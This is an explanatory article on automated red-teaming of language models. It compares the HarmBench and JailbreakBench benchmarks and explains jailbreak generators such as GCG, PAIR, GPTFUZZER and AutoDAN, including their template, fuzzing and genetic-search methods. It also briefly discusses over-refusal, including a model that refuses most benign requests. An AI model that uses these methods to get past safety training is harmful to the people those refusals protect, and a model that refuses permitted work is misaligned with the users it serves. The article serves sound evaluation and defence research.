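# Task-specific and template-based automated red-teaming: HarmBench, JailbreakBench and model-agnostic tests

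## How an automated jailbreak test works

Automated red-teaming uses programs to write prompts that try to make a language model do something it should refuse. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by continuing the text it receives. Testers attack a model to find its failures before malicious users do, so that the developer can fix them and test again. They also use the results to compare models, which requires a standard test. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) each provide a public list of harmful tasks, a set procedure for running the tests, and a judge that decides which attempts succeeded.

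### Refusals and jailbreaks

Developers train models to refuse some requests because the skills that make a model useful can also help people who mean harm. Mazeika and colleagues noted that by early 2024, models had shown preliminary abilities in writing malware, social engineering, and designing chemical and biological weapons.

One common way to teach a model to refuse is to train it further on human preferences. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had people converse with a model and pick the more harmful of two possible replies at each turn. They used these choices to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness, then trained the chatbot to produce replies that scored highly. This kind of training often gives a model a refusal mechanism, meaning that it identifies harmful requests and declines them.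 A model can be harmless by refusing every request, so the researchers also trained the scoring model to predict helpfulness.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request that its safety training should have made it refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. A model's initial training covers a far wider range of text than its safety training, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form but fail to refuse it. Researchers still classify attacks by these two reasons, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). The account is still a hypothesis,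 and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. Nobody can yet predict a model's weak points from its training data, so testers have to find them by trying prompts.

### From crowdworkers to programs

At first, people carried out these tests by hand. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who held open-ended conversations with a chatbot, mostly of one to four turns, and then rated their own success on a scale from 0 to 4. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, but about 50 of them were responsible for roughly 80% of the total, so even a dataset of that size largely reflects the ideas of a few dozen people.

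In the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated both the questioning and the judging in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) flagged the offensive answers. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for each offensive reply. This raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The model was repeating one successful line of questioning, which shows that a high success rate can come from a narrow range of questions. Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to manual testing and warned that a flawed classifier can miss whole kinds of failure.

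The argument for automation is mostly about scale. Mazeika and colleagues argue that human testers cannot explore the full range of situations that a general-purpose model will meet. Automated tests can also be repeated after each fix. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), working at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, report in *Jailbreak-Zero* that their automated method still works on a model after safety training against the failures found in the previous round. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that manual testing remains critical for discovering new kinds of attack, even as partly or fully automated testing becomes more common.

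### From behaviour to verdict

Suppose a developer has decided that its model must never give out a recipe for lemon cake. A test of that rule begins with a *behaviour*, a single forbidden task stated in a sentence, such as "Give a full recipe for lemon cake."

A *generator* turns the behaviour into one or more *test cases*, the actual prompts. The simplest generator in HarmBench uses the behaviour sentence unchanged. Another kind inserts the sentence into a template, a reusable prompt with a slot for any behaviour. More elaborate generators use a second language model to write a prompt and revise it based on the reply. Suppose the generator here produces five test cases for the lemon cake.

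Each test case then goes to the *target model*, the language model under test together with any defence around it, such as a filter on its output. HarmBench has the target generate 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This removes randomness, so the same test case should produce the same response each time.

Finally, a *judge* compares the response with the behaviour and returns a verdict. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. For most behaviours, HarmBench uses a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the purpose. They also wrote criteria for success, which the table applies to five invented responses.

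| Test case | The target model's response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A plain refusal | 0 |
| 2 | A full recipe, with the oven far too hot | 1 |
| 3 | A short history of lemon cake, without a recipe | 0 |
| 4 | A refusal in the opening sentence, then a full recipe | 1 |
| 5 | A recipe for a different forbidden cake | 0 |

The second row counts as a successful jailbreak even though the cake would burn, because the criteria include any clear attempt at the behaviour, even one with errors. The test is meant to measure whether the model refuses, not the quality of its answer. Without this rule, an incompetent model would look safe. The fourth row shows how a crude judge can err. If it only searches the response for stock refusal phrases, it can record a failed jailbreak when the user got the recipe. Researchers now dispute how much judges err and how much those errors distort comparisons.

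### A rate, or a single success

The usual summary of such verdicts is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika and colleagues define it for one behaviour, one generator and one target model:

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

The symbols follow the chain from behaviour to verdict:

- y is the behaviour, here the lemon cake recipe.
- g is the generator.
- f is the target model.
- N is the number of test cases that g produces for y, and x_i is the i-th of them.
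- T is the number of tokens that the target model writes, and f_T(x_i) is its response to x_i.
- c is the judge, which returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour y and 0 if it does not.
- Σ is the sum over all the test cases, from i = 1 to i = N.

For the lemon cake, N is 5 and the verdicts are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The ASR is (0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/5 = 2/5, or 40% of test cases.

If the test also includes a second behaviour, a recipe for plum jam, and all five of its test cases fail, the generator has succeeded with 2 of 10 test cases overall (20%). It has also succeeded at least once on 1 of the 2 behaviours (50%). Researchers call both figures an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues found in their review of the literature that definitions of ASR are frequently ambiguous and that the published code often omits the computation, so readers cannot always tell which figure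 a paper reports.

Chao and colleagues start from a different statement of the problem. They define jailbreaking as a search:

find P ∈ 𝒯* subject to JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

Here P is a prompt, LLM(P) is the target model's response to it, and G is the harmful goal, or behaviour. JUDGE is the function that checks the response against the goal. 𝒯* is the set of all token sequences of any length and is unrelated to the T in HarmBench's formula. A solution is any single prompt that works.

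By this definition, the second test case is enough to show that a jailbreak exists for the lemon cake, and the three failures are irrelevant. We still don't know whether one exists for the plum jam. Five prompts have failed, but the set 𝒯* is infinite and the sixth might succeed. A search that finds no jailbreak therefore doesn't prove that none exists. Perez and colleagues described the same limit in their own method. If no test case elicits harmful behaviour, the tester has evidence of low risk only on the kind of test cases tried.

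If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If a model has a 1% chance of giving way on each attempt, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and after 400 attempts the chance is about 98%. For a developer worried about a persistent attacker, whether any attempt succeeds therefore matters more than the success rate per attempt.

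A yes-or-no result is of little help in ranking models. In the results of Mazeika and colleagues, at least some test cases succeeded against every text model, so all the models would have received the same result. That is presumably why JailbreakBench also publishes percentages, despite its yes-or-no definition. It takes one prompt for each of its 100 behaviours and reports the share of behaviours for which that prompt worked. Some other red-teaming does not use rates. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red-teaming used as "existence proof", which produces a set of instructive failures without claiming to measure how common they are.

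### What the generator can see

A success rate also depends on how much the generator knows about its target. The taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, includes the attacker's access and knowledge among the properties by which it classifies attacks. Three levels of access recur in jailbreak testing:

- With white-box access, the generator can use the target model's internal parameters, and can therefore calculate how a change to the prompt would shift the response.
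- With black-box access, the generator can send prompts to the target model and read what comes back, but cannot look inside.
- With transfer access, the generator has no contact with the target model while it works, and the tester takes test cases developed on another model and gives them to the target.

JailbreakBench asks everyone who submits a new attack to label it as one of these. The label matters because companies keep the parameters of many leading models private. HarmBench therefore has no results from white-box generators for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, but it does for openly available models such as Llama 2. The averages over all generators for GPT-4 and Llama 2 come from different sets of tests, and a reader comparing them should allow for that.

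### Evaluation before the benchmarks

Before 2024, tests differed in much more than access, because nearly every research group built its own. Mazeika and colleagues surveyed ten papers covering 18 automated red-teaming methods and counted at least nine distinct evaluation setups. One group used 40 behaviours and judged the responses by hand. Another used 100 behaviours and a small trained classifier. A third used 42 behaviours and gave GPT-4, as the judge, the prompt and the response but not the behaviour it was supposed to check. Elsewhere, GPT-4 received all three.

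The papers also had few methods in common. Three of the ten tested only one method. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a white-box generator, came closest to being a common reference point, appearing in six papers. But those six used it in five different setups, so its scores could not be used to compare results across papers.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the target model generates could change the ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges used in earlier work. No one had standardized that number, so they concluded that comparisons across papers were "effectively meaningless".

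Chao and colleagues came to a similar conclusion and raised two other problems. Researchers measured the resources an attack used in incompatible ways, so readers could not tell which methods needed more. Many results were also impossible to reproduce, because the researchers had withheld their prompts, relied on closed code or tested a commercial model that its owner kept changing.

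## Task-specific testing in HarmBench and JailbreakBench

HarmBench and JailbreakBench are both task-specific. Each starts from a fixed list of behaviours, and a test case succeeds only if the model's response carries out the behaviour it targets. Mazeika and colleagues call this "targeted red teaming", in which the tester optimizes inputs to make a model produce a specific type of output.

In an open-ended search, like those of Ganguli and colleagues and of Perez and colleagues, any bad output counts as a success. Such a search can find failures that nobody had thought to list, but its results are hard to compare. If one generator finds a thousand insults and another finds a single working piece of malware, there is no obvious way to decide which did better. With a shared list of tasks, every generator attempts the same ones and the judge has a definite question to answer.

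People still have to write the list of behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the behaviours by hand and that only the generators are automatic. They doubt that the choice should be fully automatic, because what counts as harmful depends on context and may vary between users. A failure that the list's writers did not foresee therefore goes untested, however good the generator is.

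HarmBench and JailbreakBench keep the tasks constant, but a generator can write new prompts for each model, whereas a static test suite also keeps the wording constant. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites a system called ASTRAL, which writes new tests automatically and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than static test suites did. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) still cites HarmBench and JailbreakBench as the field's standardized evaluation frameworks more than two years after their release.

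### The 510 behaviours in HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues looked for tasks that most reasonable people would not want a publicly available model to perform. They used GPT-4 to condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, and several of the researchers then wrote behaviours by hand, guided by the summary. The 510 behaviours fall into seven semantic categories, or kinds of harm: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment and bullying, other illegal activities, and "general harm", which includes privacy violations and the promotion of unsafe practices.

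HarmBench's summary of four policies may not match any one of them, or any other organization's policy. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for judging content against a policy that the user can change, compared verdicts on a subset of HarmBench and attributed some of the disagreements to this merging of policies. Mismatches are most likely in borderline cases involving cybersecurity, weapons or evasion techniques, which another list of hazards may classify differently. Developers should therefore check a successful HarmBench attack against their own policies before calling it a breach.

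A second classification, by functional category, records what the target model receives.

| Functional category | Behaviours | Of these, for validation | What the target model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | 40 | A self-contained request |
| Contextual | 100 | 20 | A request and a passage of text that it refers to |
| Copyright | 100 | 20 | A request for protected text, such as song lyrics |
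| Multimodal | 110 | 20 | A request and an image that it refers to |

The standard behaviours follow the pattern of earlier lists such as AdvBench, which was released with the generator GCG. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench when they treated different wordings of a task as one. The generator is meant to reword requests, so including rewordings in the list means counting the same task several times.

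The other three categories were largely new to such tests. One contextual behaviour includes a fictional voter's profile and calls for an email to convince her of false claims about an election. Fifty of the multimodal behaviours involve solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out.

Mazeika and colleagues judge copyright behaviours separately. For other behaviours, a clear attempt at the task counts as success. But a failed attempt at a song's real lyrics is hard to distinguish from an original song in the same style, so for copyright behaviours the response must contain the protected text itself. Their program splits the original into overlapping chunks, computes a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) for each, and looks for matching hashes in the response. This method tolerates small differences in wording and allowed the researchers to publish the hashes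 without the texts.

Under the stricter rule, a low score may reflect inability rather than refusal. Success rates on copyright behaviours rose in the largest models, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller ones could not reproduce the texts. The "clear attempt" rule avoids this confusion elsewhere.

### Choosing requests that a model should refuse

Many requests that sound dangerous have ordinary uses. For example, an encryption function may be wanted for security software or for ransomware. Mazeika and colleagues call such requests dual-intent and found them throughout earlier test sets. A benchmark that includes them penalizes models for being useful. For HarmBench, they made several passes through the candidate requests, removing or altering dual-intent ones until it seemed highly unlikely that most people would have a benign reason to want a model to comply.

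HarmBench also considers whether a model adds anything to what a search engine already provides. A model that reveals a forbidden lemon cake recipe does little harm if the first page of search results has ten. But a model that reads a list of the user's ingredients and adapts the recipe to them offers something a search engine cannot. The contextual and multimodal behaviours are meant to capture this additional harm, since they depend on a specific document or picture.

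To check, one of the researchers took 20 random behaviours from each of three lists and spent up to ten minutes per behaviour searching Google for a page that effectively carried it out. They found one for 55% of the behaviours sampled from MaliciousInstruct, an earlier list, 50% of those from AdvBench, and none of the contextual behaviours from HarmBench.

The contrast is large, but the experiment was small, and finding none in 20 is compatible with a true share of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level. A more patient or expert searcher might also have found more, and Mazeika and colleagues describe the figures as a lower bound. They did not require every behaviour to pass this test, because developers may also want to prevent harm that a search engine could assist. The result therefore doesn't extend to the 200 standard behaviours, which resemble those in AdvBench.

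Models also refused the contextual behaviours less often. When the test case was the undisguised request, ASR averaged 23.9% across models for standard behaviours and 46.2% for contextual ones. Models therefore complied more often with the tasks where they offer the most beyond a search engine. This may be because safety training included few requests that come with a long document, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

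### Held-out tasks and a second judge

HarmBench has 100 behaviours for validation and 410 for testing. Researchers may use the validation set to develop an attack or a defence, but may not tune on the test set or on reworded versions of its behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues split the behaviours so that both sets contain every functional category, then adjusted the split by hand.

The split helps show whether a generator is really automatic. If a researcher adjusts the settings for each behaviour until something works, the researcher is partly responsible for the success. The generator gets no such help on tasks held back until the end. Mazeika and colleagues knew of only one earlier evaluation of automated red-teaming with an official held-out set, a 2023 competition that some of them had organized.

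The judge needs similar protection. Some generators use a judge to test prompts during their search, and in several earlier papers the same judge then computed the final score. The generator can then find prompts whose responses the judge wrongly counts as successes, even though they don't contain the forbidden material. HarmBench therefore includes a second judge for use during the search, built from a different base model and trained on half of the data. The two judges still share many errors. On a set of responses labelled by people, the final judge made 41 errors, and the second judge made 26 of the same ones.

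### The first run of HarmBench

In HarmBench, a generator writes attack prompts, the target model responds, and a judge decides whether each attack succeeded. In the first run, Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 generators from 12 papers on 33 models, 24 open and nine closed. None of the generators worked well on every model, but each model was vulnerable to at least one of them.

Mazeika and colleagues had to alter some of the generators to run so many side by side. Several of the original methods used a commercial model to write or assess prompts. The researchers replaced it with Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available model, which lowered the cost and let them compare how much computation each method used. They note that this change can make a method less effective. Another method used a specially trained model to rewrite requests in persuasive language, but they had to do without that model because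 its developers had not released it. A HarmBench score therefore applies only to HarmBench's version of a generator, and the original might do better.

The collection omits some methods. Two from Perez and colleagues required too much compute because they train a new attacking model for every behaviour. Another, MasterKey, had no complete public code. The collection therefore leans towards methods that were public, needed less compute and were easy to apply to a long list of tasks.

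The 33 models' defences came mostly from training. Mazeika and colleagues chose to focus on these "model-level" defences and exclude "system-level" ones, such as filters that a developer places around a finished model. Claude and Gemini were exceptions because outsiders could not switch off their filters, so their scores measure the model and its filter together.

### JailbreakBench and its pairs of requests

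JailbreakBench has a shorter list of 100 harmful behaviours, ten in each of ten categories, which Chao and colleagues chose with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. The categories are harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual content, privacy, expert advice (tailored legal, economic or medical advice), and government decision-making. The researchers wrote 55 behaviours themselves and took 45 from AdvBench, HarmBench and the competition that preceded it. They kept the list to 100 so that people could test new attacks and defences quickly, and checked that a model could carry out each task in text alone.

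Every harmful behaviour has a benign partner on the same topic. For example, one harmful request is for the business model of a fake charity that enriches its owner, and the benign one is for a description of businesses that have misused charitable donations. A filter that blocks any prompt with suspicious words about charities would stop both. It would look excellent if tested only on the harmful requests, but testing it on the benign ones would show that it also blocks legitimate prompts.

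HarmBench has no matching list of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The HarmBench paper addresses this problem for its own trained defence by separately testing the model's general conversational ability.

JailbreakBench accepts any defence but flags those that lead to refusals on more than 90% of its benign requests. This limit is loose, since Llama-2, one of the benchmark's target models, would pass despite refusing more than 60% of these requests without any defence. Chao and colleagues call the benign set a simple sanity check that cannot replace a proper test of usefulness. They also acknowledge that some of the benign requests are borderline, and that companies might disagree about whether a model should refuse them.

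The first version of JailbreakBench had four target models: Vicuna and Llama-2, which anyone can download, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offers only as a service. They use greedy decoding, as in HarmBench, but by default they generate at most 150 tokens, compared with 512 in HarmBench.

### The artifact repository and leaderboard

Chao and colleagues store each attack's results as artifacts, which contain the prompt, the response, the verdict, the generator's settings and the number of queries it made. Anyone who doubts a published success rate can read the responses and judge them again. The first collection covered four attacks: GCG, PAIR (in which one language model writes prompts for another and revises them after each reply), a random-search method, and a popular hand-written template from the website Jailbreak Chat. That site later went offline, which illustrates why the researchers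 wanted an archive.

HarmBench's test cases have also been public since 26 February 2024. The first version of the JailbreakBench paper said they were not, an error that Chao and colleagues later corrected. JailbreakBench differs in that every submission includes artifacts and the collection is meant to grow.

To submit an attack, a researcher runs the prompts through the benchmark's code, states what access the attack needed, and sends in the artifacts. Submissions may not use the benchmark's judge during the search, and the maintainers may inspect the artifacts by hand for false successes. The attacker also may not change the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) or write the opening words of the model's reply.

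A public leaderboard lists the results for each combination of attack, model and defence. It also shows how much effort an attack takes, since methods with similar success rates can differ greatly in effort. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 69% of the behaviours with an average of 34 queries, and GCG succeeded on 80% with about 256,000. The random-search method appears to need only two queries on average, but Chao and colleagues did not count the queries used to prepare its template and starting text.

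Chao and colleagues showed their results to leading AI companies before releasing working jailbreaks, and gave three reasons for publishing them despite the risk. The code for most attacks was already public, search engines could supply most of the information that the behaviours request, and developers could make models safer by training them on the stored prompts. The argument about search engines applies better to JailbreakBench's behaviours than to HarmBench's contextual behaviours, which Mazeika's team designed so that a search would not help.

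A developer can train a model to refuse the published prompts and still leave it vulnerable to other prompts. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) warn that open prompts and open judges can inflate scores without improving robustness. Their benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, applies 12 attacks to 264 harmful prompts. They publish overall results but keep the exact attacks, the transformed prompts and the code private, letting only authorized auditors and researchers inspect them.

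That arrangement protects the test but limits independent checking, since most readers have to trust the auditors. The warning from Maple and colleagues applies most strongly when a tester reuses stored prompts. It applies less when a generator writes new prompts for the model being tested, although the behaviours are still public and a developer can train on those too.

### Fixed generators and open ones

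The two benchmarks standardize different parts of the test. HarmBench includes generators with fixed implementations, so a new model is tested with the same generators as earlier ones. JailbreakBench standardizes the behaviours, the judge, the models' settings and a group of defences. Chao and colleagues "standardize evaluation of test-time defenses but not attack implementations" because they expect a good attack to differ from one defence to the next.

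A test-time defence works around a finished model while people use it, much like the system-level defences in HarmBench's vocabulary. JailbreakBench began with five:

- SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, randomly alters some of the characters in each, and compares the model's responses.
- The perplexity filter blocks prompts that a language model finds very improbable, as it would a string of random symbols.
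- Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and passes what remains to a safety classifier.
- Synonym substitution replaces some of the words with synonyms.
- A fifth defence removes words that are not in an English dictionary.

The choice of attack can change whether a defence appears to work. GCG adds a string of optimized tokens to a request, and the result often looks like gibberish. On Vicuna, the perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 80% of behaviours to 3%, so a test using only GCG would have suggested that the defence worked. But the success rate of PAIR, which writes ordinary sentences, stayed at 69%, and that of the hand-written template stayed at 90%.

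Even the 3% is probably too favourable to the filter, because Chao and colleagues produced the prompts against Vicuna without the filter and then replayed them with it in place. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for strings that jailbreak the model and read like normal text. Researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence *adaptive*. Chao and colleagues say that prompts developed on the undefended model can only give a lower bound on the success of the best attack.

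Mazeika and colleagues agree that testing a system-level defence requires adaptive attacks, that such attacks are highly specific to the defence, and that without them it is hard to tell a strong defence from one that nobody has tested properly. They concluded that a fixed set of generators could not test these defences fairly, so they left them out of their first comparison. Chao's team wanted to include system-level defences, so they did not limit the benchmark to a fixed set of attacks.

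HarmBench is therefore the better choice for comparing generators, or for comparing models whose defences come from training. Because the tests are the same for everyone, a difference in scores is less likely to reflect the skill of whoever ran them. But HarmBench contains no tests aimed at a new defence, and a developer who knows which tests it contains can prepare for them. Similarly, a model that Mazeika's team trained against GCG improved much less against generators unlike GCG.

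JailbreakBench lets anyone submit an attack that exploits the weakness of one particular defence, but a given defence may not have received one. A defence with a low attack success rate on the leaderboard may be strong, or it may have been tested only with replayed prompts. To find out which, the reader has to open the entry and see which attacks people have tried.

The division reflects design and emphasis, and users can depart from it. HarmBench's code can also test system-level defences, though Mazeika and colleagues left such tests to future work. JailbreakBench came with baseline attacks in standard settings.

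### Neither benchmark is a template method

Most of the baseline generators in HarmBench and JailbreakBench adapt to a model, as the table shows, although people sometimes describe the benchmarks as collections of jailbreak templates or as tests that don't depend on the model being tested. Both do include templates. HarmBench's Human Jailbreaks generator inserts every behaviour into a fixed set of prompts that people had shared online, and JailbreakBench has one template, taken from Jailbreak Chat.

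| What the generator uses | HarmBench's first run (text) | JailbreakBench's baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the target model | Direct Request, Human Jailbreaks, Zero-Shot, PAP | Jailbreak Chat template |
| The target's replies | PAIR, TAP | PAIR |
| The target's probabilities or gradients | GCG, GCG-Multi, PEZ, GBDA, UAT, AutoPrompt, Stochastic Few-Shot, AutoDAN | GCG on open models, random search |
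| Another model | GCG-Transfer, TAP-Transfer | GCG on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

The first row contains the model-agnostic tests. Direct Request sends the behaviour sentence unchanged, and Zero-Shot and PAP have a language model write the prompts without optimizing them for any target. In the second and third rows, the test cases depend on the target, so two models may receive entirely different prompts for the same behaviour. Some methods combine hand-written text with optimization. AutoDAN starts from hand-written jailbreaks and evolves them against the target, and the random-search method in JailbreakBench places its optimized text inside a hand-written template.

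Chao and colleagues draw the same distinction when they compare their work with two broader benchmarks. DecodingTrust and TrustLLM evaluate only static templates, not algorithms that search for a prompt.

The confusion may come from how people use the benchmarks. Adapting test cases to a model is slow. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor to generate a single test case for a fairly small model, so generating one for each of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours would take more than five days. Both teams have published prompts that a tester can download and run in a fraction of the time. Running the prompts that GCG generated for Vicuna on a new model is a transfer test, which measures how well Vicuna's weaknesses carry over to the new model.

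## How template-based generators write test prompts

A tester who cannot spend twenty minutes of computing time on every test case can write one prompt pattern and reuse it for the whole list of behaviours. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, describe such a pattern, a template, as a text with two parts: a scenario that sets the context for the conversation, and a placeholder that can hold any harmful question. In symbols:

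t(y) = a + y + b

Here y is the behaviour, a is the fixed text before the slot, b is the fixed text after it, and + joins the pieces. To test the lemon cake and then the plum jam, the tester changes only y.

Yu and colleagues kept only templates that could accept any question without further editing, which excluded prompts written around one particular request. They also rewrote multi-turn templates as single prompts, so that each test would need only one query to the target model.

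Some generators use a template to instruct a second language model, which then writes the test prompt. The template is a set of instructions with a slot for the behaviour. The target model receives only the finished prompt, and two prompts from the same template may not have a sentence in common.

### Fixed templates

HarmBench's Human Jailbreaks generator puts each behaviour into every template in a fixed set, then stops. It does no searching. Yu and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 77 templates and 100 harmful questions, which made 7,700 prompts for each model. With HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, those 77 templates would make 30,800 prompts.

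Filling a slot takes almost no compute, so nearly all of a test's compute goes to generating the target's responses and judging them. The prompts are model-agnostic, so the tester can prepare them all before choosing a model to test.

The templates carry some information about earlier models, because people tend to share prompts that have worked. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, used ten templates from Jailbreak Chat as a reference point for human skill. They acknowledged that picking the most successful templates introduced a strong selection bias.

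Developers can also train a model to refuse well-known templates. Yu and colleagues describe a template that worked on an older version of ChatGPT but failed on a newer one. With some text added at the beginning, it worked on both. This single case suggests that the newer model had learned to refuse a particular wording more than the approach behind it. A tester who tried only the original template would record an improvement that a small edit can undo.

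### GPTFUZZER and its pool of templates

GPTFUZZER automates that kind of edit. Yu and colleagues borrowed the idea from fuzzing, a way of testing ordinary software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. The inputs to GPTFUZZER are a pool of hand-written templates (the seeds), one or more behaviours, a language model that rewrites text, and a judge. Each round has five steps:

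1. The program selects a template from the pool.
2. The rewriting model alters it.
3. The program inserts the behaviours into the new template and sends the resulting prompts to the target model.
4. The judge labels each response as a success or a failure.
5. The new template joins the pool if at least one response succeeded. Otherwise the program discards it.

The target's answers therefore determine which templates are kept, but the rewriting model never receives those answers. It receives a template and one of five instructions: write a new scenario in a similar style, merge two templates, add text at the beginning, shorten the template, or rephrase it. Yu and colleagues used ChatGPT for this and sampled its output randomly, so the same instruction could produce many different results.

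The search stops when it runs out of queries or, if it targets a single behaviour, at the first success. Yu and colleagues allowed 500 queries for a single behaviour and 50,000 for a set of 100. The larger test uses 100 queries on each new template, one per behaviour, so the limit is enough for 500 new templates.

A search of this length needs a fast judge. Yu and colleagues trained a small classifier on responses they had labelled by hand. It matched their labels on 96% of 1,540 held-out responses and took 37 seconds, while GPT-4 matched 92% and took nearly an hour and a half. The held-out responses came from new questions but the same 77 templates, so the check did not measure how well the classifier handles responses to the new templates that GPTFUZZER generates.

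### One round with invented scores

Some templates are much more productive than others, so the program should return to the good ones. It should also keep trying the rest, because a template with a poor record may simply have had few chances. One of the selection rules that Yu and colleagues tested, known as UCB (upper confidence bound), balances the two aims with a score for each template:

score = r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

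Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, N is the number of rounds played, n is the number of times the program has selected this template, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term, a bonus that shrinks each time the program selects the template.

Suppose the pool holds three templates after ten rounds, and c is 0.5.

| Template | Average reward (r̄) | Times selected (n) | Bonus | Score |
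|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 6 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.30 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The program selects C, which has the worst record but only one trial. The rewriting model shortens C into a new template, D. The program inserts five behaviours into D, and two of the five responses succeed, so the reward is 0.40. D joins the pool, and C's average rises to (0.10 + 0.40)/2 = 0.25. If all five responses had failed, the program would have discarded D, and C's average would have dropped to 0.05.

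D has not yet been selected when the next round begins. If it starts with an average reward of zero, its bonus alone gives it a score of 1.09, compared with 0.88 for C, 0.85 for B and 0.81 for A. The program therefore selects D, a descendant of C, before it returns to A or B. If D also has successful descendants, the search can spend many rounds on one family of similar templates.

Yu and colleagues noticed this problem and designed another rule, MCTS-Explore, to counter it. The program arranges the templates in a family tree and works down from the top, moving at each level to the child with the best score. At every level there is a fixed chance that it stops and selects the template it has reached, so older templates get further trials. It also reduces the reward for long lines of descent:

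adjusted reward = max(reward − α × path length, β)

The constant α is the penalty for each step in the path, and β is the minimum reward for any success. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.05, a reward of 0.40 at the end of a path of length three is reduced to 0.10.

On a small Llama 2 model, the best single template from MCTS-Explore worked on 60% of the 100 behaviours, compared with 55% for UCB, 37% for random selection and 29% for taking the templates in turn. The five-behaviour gap between the top two could be chance, but both did far better than the two methods that don't use scores. Using several kinds of edit also helped. With only one kind, the best template worked on between 23% (shortening) and 47% (merging two templates) of behaviours.

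### AutoDAN's genetic search

GPTFUZZER receives no guidance from a failed attempt, because a near miss and a flat refusal both score zero. AutoDAN uses a finer measure, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, took from GCG. It requires access to the target model's probabilities. The tester chooses a target string, an opening for the reply in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. The program then calculates how likely the model is to begin that way:

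L = −log P(r₁, …, r_k | t(y)) = −Σ log P(r_j | t(y), r₁, …, r_{j−1})

Here r₁ to r_k are the tokens of the target string, t(y) is the prompt, and the sum runs over the k tokens. L is the loss, which falls as this agreeable opening becomes more probable. If the string has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, its probability is 0.1 and its loss is 2.30. An edit that raises the first token's probability to 1 would double the string's probability to 0.2 and cut the loss to 1.61. The model would still usually refuse, but the search would have made some measurable progress.

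Liu and colleagues use an opening because nobody can specify the correct full answer to a harmful request in advance, while the same form of opening suits every behaviour. A low loss doesn't guarantee success, because a model can begin by agreeing and then write something harmless. The tester therefore still needs a judge for the final response.

AutoDAN starts from one hand-written prompt of a well-known type, in which the user asks the model to play a character without restrictions. GPT-4 rewrites this prototype many times to create a population of variants. A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, then improves the population:

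- **Fitness.** Each prompt receives a score S = −L, so a prompt that makes the agreeable opening more likely scores higher.
- **Selection.** The best tenth of the prompts pass to the next generation unchanged. The program draws parents for the remaining places at random, with a probability proportional to e^S.
- **Crossover.** With a probability of 0.5, two parents exchange sentences at up to five points.
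- **Mutation.** With a probability of 0.01, GPT-4 rewrites the result.

If three candidate parent prompts have scores of −1, −2 and −3, their chances of selection are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Even the weakest prompt can be selected, which preserves sentences that may be useful in another combination.

Liu and colleagues found that this version could stop improving, so they added a search over individual words. Each word receives the average score of the prompts that contain it, and high-scoring words can replace near-synonyms in other prompts. To reduce fluctuations, the program averages each word's score with its score from the previous round. It runs five rounds of word changes for every round of sentence exchange.

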